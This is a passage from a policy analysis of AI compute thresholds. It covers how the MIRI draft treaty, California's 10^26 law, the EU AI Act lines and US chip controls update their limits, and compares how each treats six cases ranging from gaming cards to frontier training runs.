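Drafters first have to decide whether a limit should rise or fall over time. A ceiling meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise, because Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be 125 times too low in three years. The EU's systemic-risk threshold would have to rise to keep covering only the leading models, but fall to keep covering a particular level of capability.

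California wrote 10^26 into its statute, so only the legislature can change it. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definition each year, but legislators can ignore these recommendations. Companies get a stable number and voters can see who is responsible for it, but an outdated threshold can remain in force for years because legislators don't have time to pass a bill.

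The EU delegates more, because the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 line. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can revise the 10^23 line even more easily, because it appears only in the Commission's own guidelines.

American chip controls are the best example of how quickly an agency can update a limit when Congress has delegated the power to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to Nvidia's A800 with a new test within a year, without waiting for Congress. But it used the same power to loosen the controls in January 2026, so people who want a strict limit can't rely on an agency to keep it strict. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would also have to state clearly that an agency may change a threshold.

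The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure for changing its limits. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of an unmonitored cluster, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body could also test models trained within the limits, so that evidence of unexpected ability would prompt a change.

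A thirty-day emergency change is long enough to stop a declared training run. It is less useful for reducing the permitted size of clusters, because the draft gives countries 120 days to move existing clusters into monitored facilities when the treaty begins. An emergency cut from 16 H100s to 8 could expire before most owners had found a facility for their machines. Either country could also let an emergency change lapse, so the procedure works only while both agree about the danger.

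The draft also schedules a review conference every three years, compared with every five for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. At the threefold annual rate, a run limit would weaken 27-fold between conferences. A conference every three years can review whether the institutions work, but the numerical limits need review much more often.

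A rule could instead lower its limit automatically, for instance by two-thirds every year, which would keep it current without further votes. However, the rule would have to specify a rate, and the estimates above range from 2.1-fold to 20-fold.

The cluster limit would have to fall too. If the ceiling dropped threefold a year, keeping the two-year gap would mean cutting the limit from 16 H100s to a single H100 after two and a half years, and to a single RTX 4090 after three and a half. Enforcing the updated limits would soon require monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues hope to avoid by restricting research. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restriction on research.

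### Six cases

The table compares how the MIRI draft, California's law, the EU thresholds and the November 2026 chip rule treat the same cases, to show where each covers too much or too little. The gaming cards are RTX 4090s, and the H100s compute with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed. "No duty" means only that the rule in that column imposes none.

| Case | MIRI draft | California | EU lines | November 2026 chip rule |
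|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card: TPP of 5,285, 2 × 10^21 FLOP a year | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| 50 gaming cards in one room: TPP of 264,250, at most 10^23 FLOP a year | Monitored facility. **Too much** for a games business | No duty | No duty unless the owner trains and releases a general-purpose model | No duty; 2% of the limit |
| University with 32 H100s: TPP of 506,368, 10^24 FLOP a year | Monitored facility, as intended | No duty; 10^26 FLOP would take a century | No duty for pure research; disclosure if it releases a general-purpose model above 10^23 | No duty unless it supplies restricted companies |
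| Weather centre with 1,000 H100s, training a forecasting model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Monitored facility and prior approval. **Too much** | No duty | No duty; the model does only one thing | No duty, although its TPP is 15.8 million |
| Company fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on 50 billion tokens: 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval, but easy to evade | No duty. **Too little** if the change is dangerous | No duty; 1% of the limit for modifications. **Too little** if the change is dangerous | No duty unless a restricted company rents more than about 760 H100s abroad |
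| Frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | Prohibited; 500 times the ceiling | Disclosure | Systemic-risk duties if the model reaches the EU market | Depends on the customer and the country |

**Gaming cards.** None of the four rules would affect the owner of one card. The 50 cards exceed the MIRI speed limit by about 4%, though their 1,200 gigabytes of memory are within the memory limit. The owner could comply by removing three cards. Even with perfect links, all 50 would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would require inspections of a business that could hardly exceed the ceiling. Exempting machines that customers use separately would help, but inspectors would have to check that nobody linked them at night.

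The university's 32 H100s could reach the MIRI ceiling in a year, so covering them serves the draft's purpose. The burden is still considerable, because students would have to work in a building open to foreign inspectors or use the machines remotely. The cluster could pass the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about five weeks, but the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so the university's duties would depend on what it did with the model.

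**The weather centre.** The MIRI draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so the centre would need monitoring even if it only ran conventional simulations. No FLOP limit would apply to those simulations, since they don't train anything. Training the forecasting model would take about 14 hours, but the centre would first need the inspectors' approval unless the treaty's technical body exempted such work, as it probably should. The EU rule avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do, and the chip rule avoids it because it depends on who receives the computing.

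The company's fine-tuning job would exceed the draft's monitoring threshold, but 16 H100s could finish it in about 15 days outside any declared facility, so reporting would depend largely on the company's honesty. The EU and California do not regulate the job, which is reasonable for most commercial fine-tuning.

None of the four rules would reliably catch a small harmful modification. For example, training the same model on 1,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than half an hour of arithmetic for one H100. A FLOP limit low enough to cover this training would also cover almost every machine learning course.

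The frontier run would take about two months. The MIRI draft would stop it, while the EU and California would let it go ahead with conditions. Whether those conditions are too weak depends on how dangerous the model is, which neither FLOP line measures. Later models that are just as capable could also fall below the lines. If the computing needed fell tenfold a year, a developer could match this model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, below California's line, and with 5 × 10^24 after two, below the EU's.

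The chip rule does not cover an American company doing the run in Texas, which is what its drafters intended. If a Beijing company rented the same 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, it would receive 132 times the limit, and the chip supplier would need a licence. On ChinaTalk's reading, the rule would not apply if the company rented them in Virginia, so it covers too little for a rule meant to restrict China's access to computing.

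After four years of threefold annual progress, the 50 gaming cards could train a model to match today's 10^24 FLOP model in about six weeks, if the links between them didn't slow the training. Supporters of the MIRI draft could fairly say that the limit looks excessive now only because it has to last. The cards' owner could reply that the draft also restricts research to prevent that progress, so there is little reason to inspect the cards if the restriction works.
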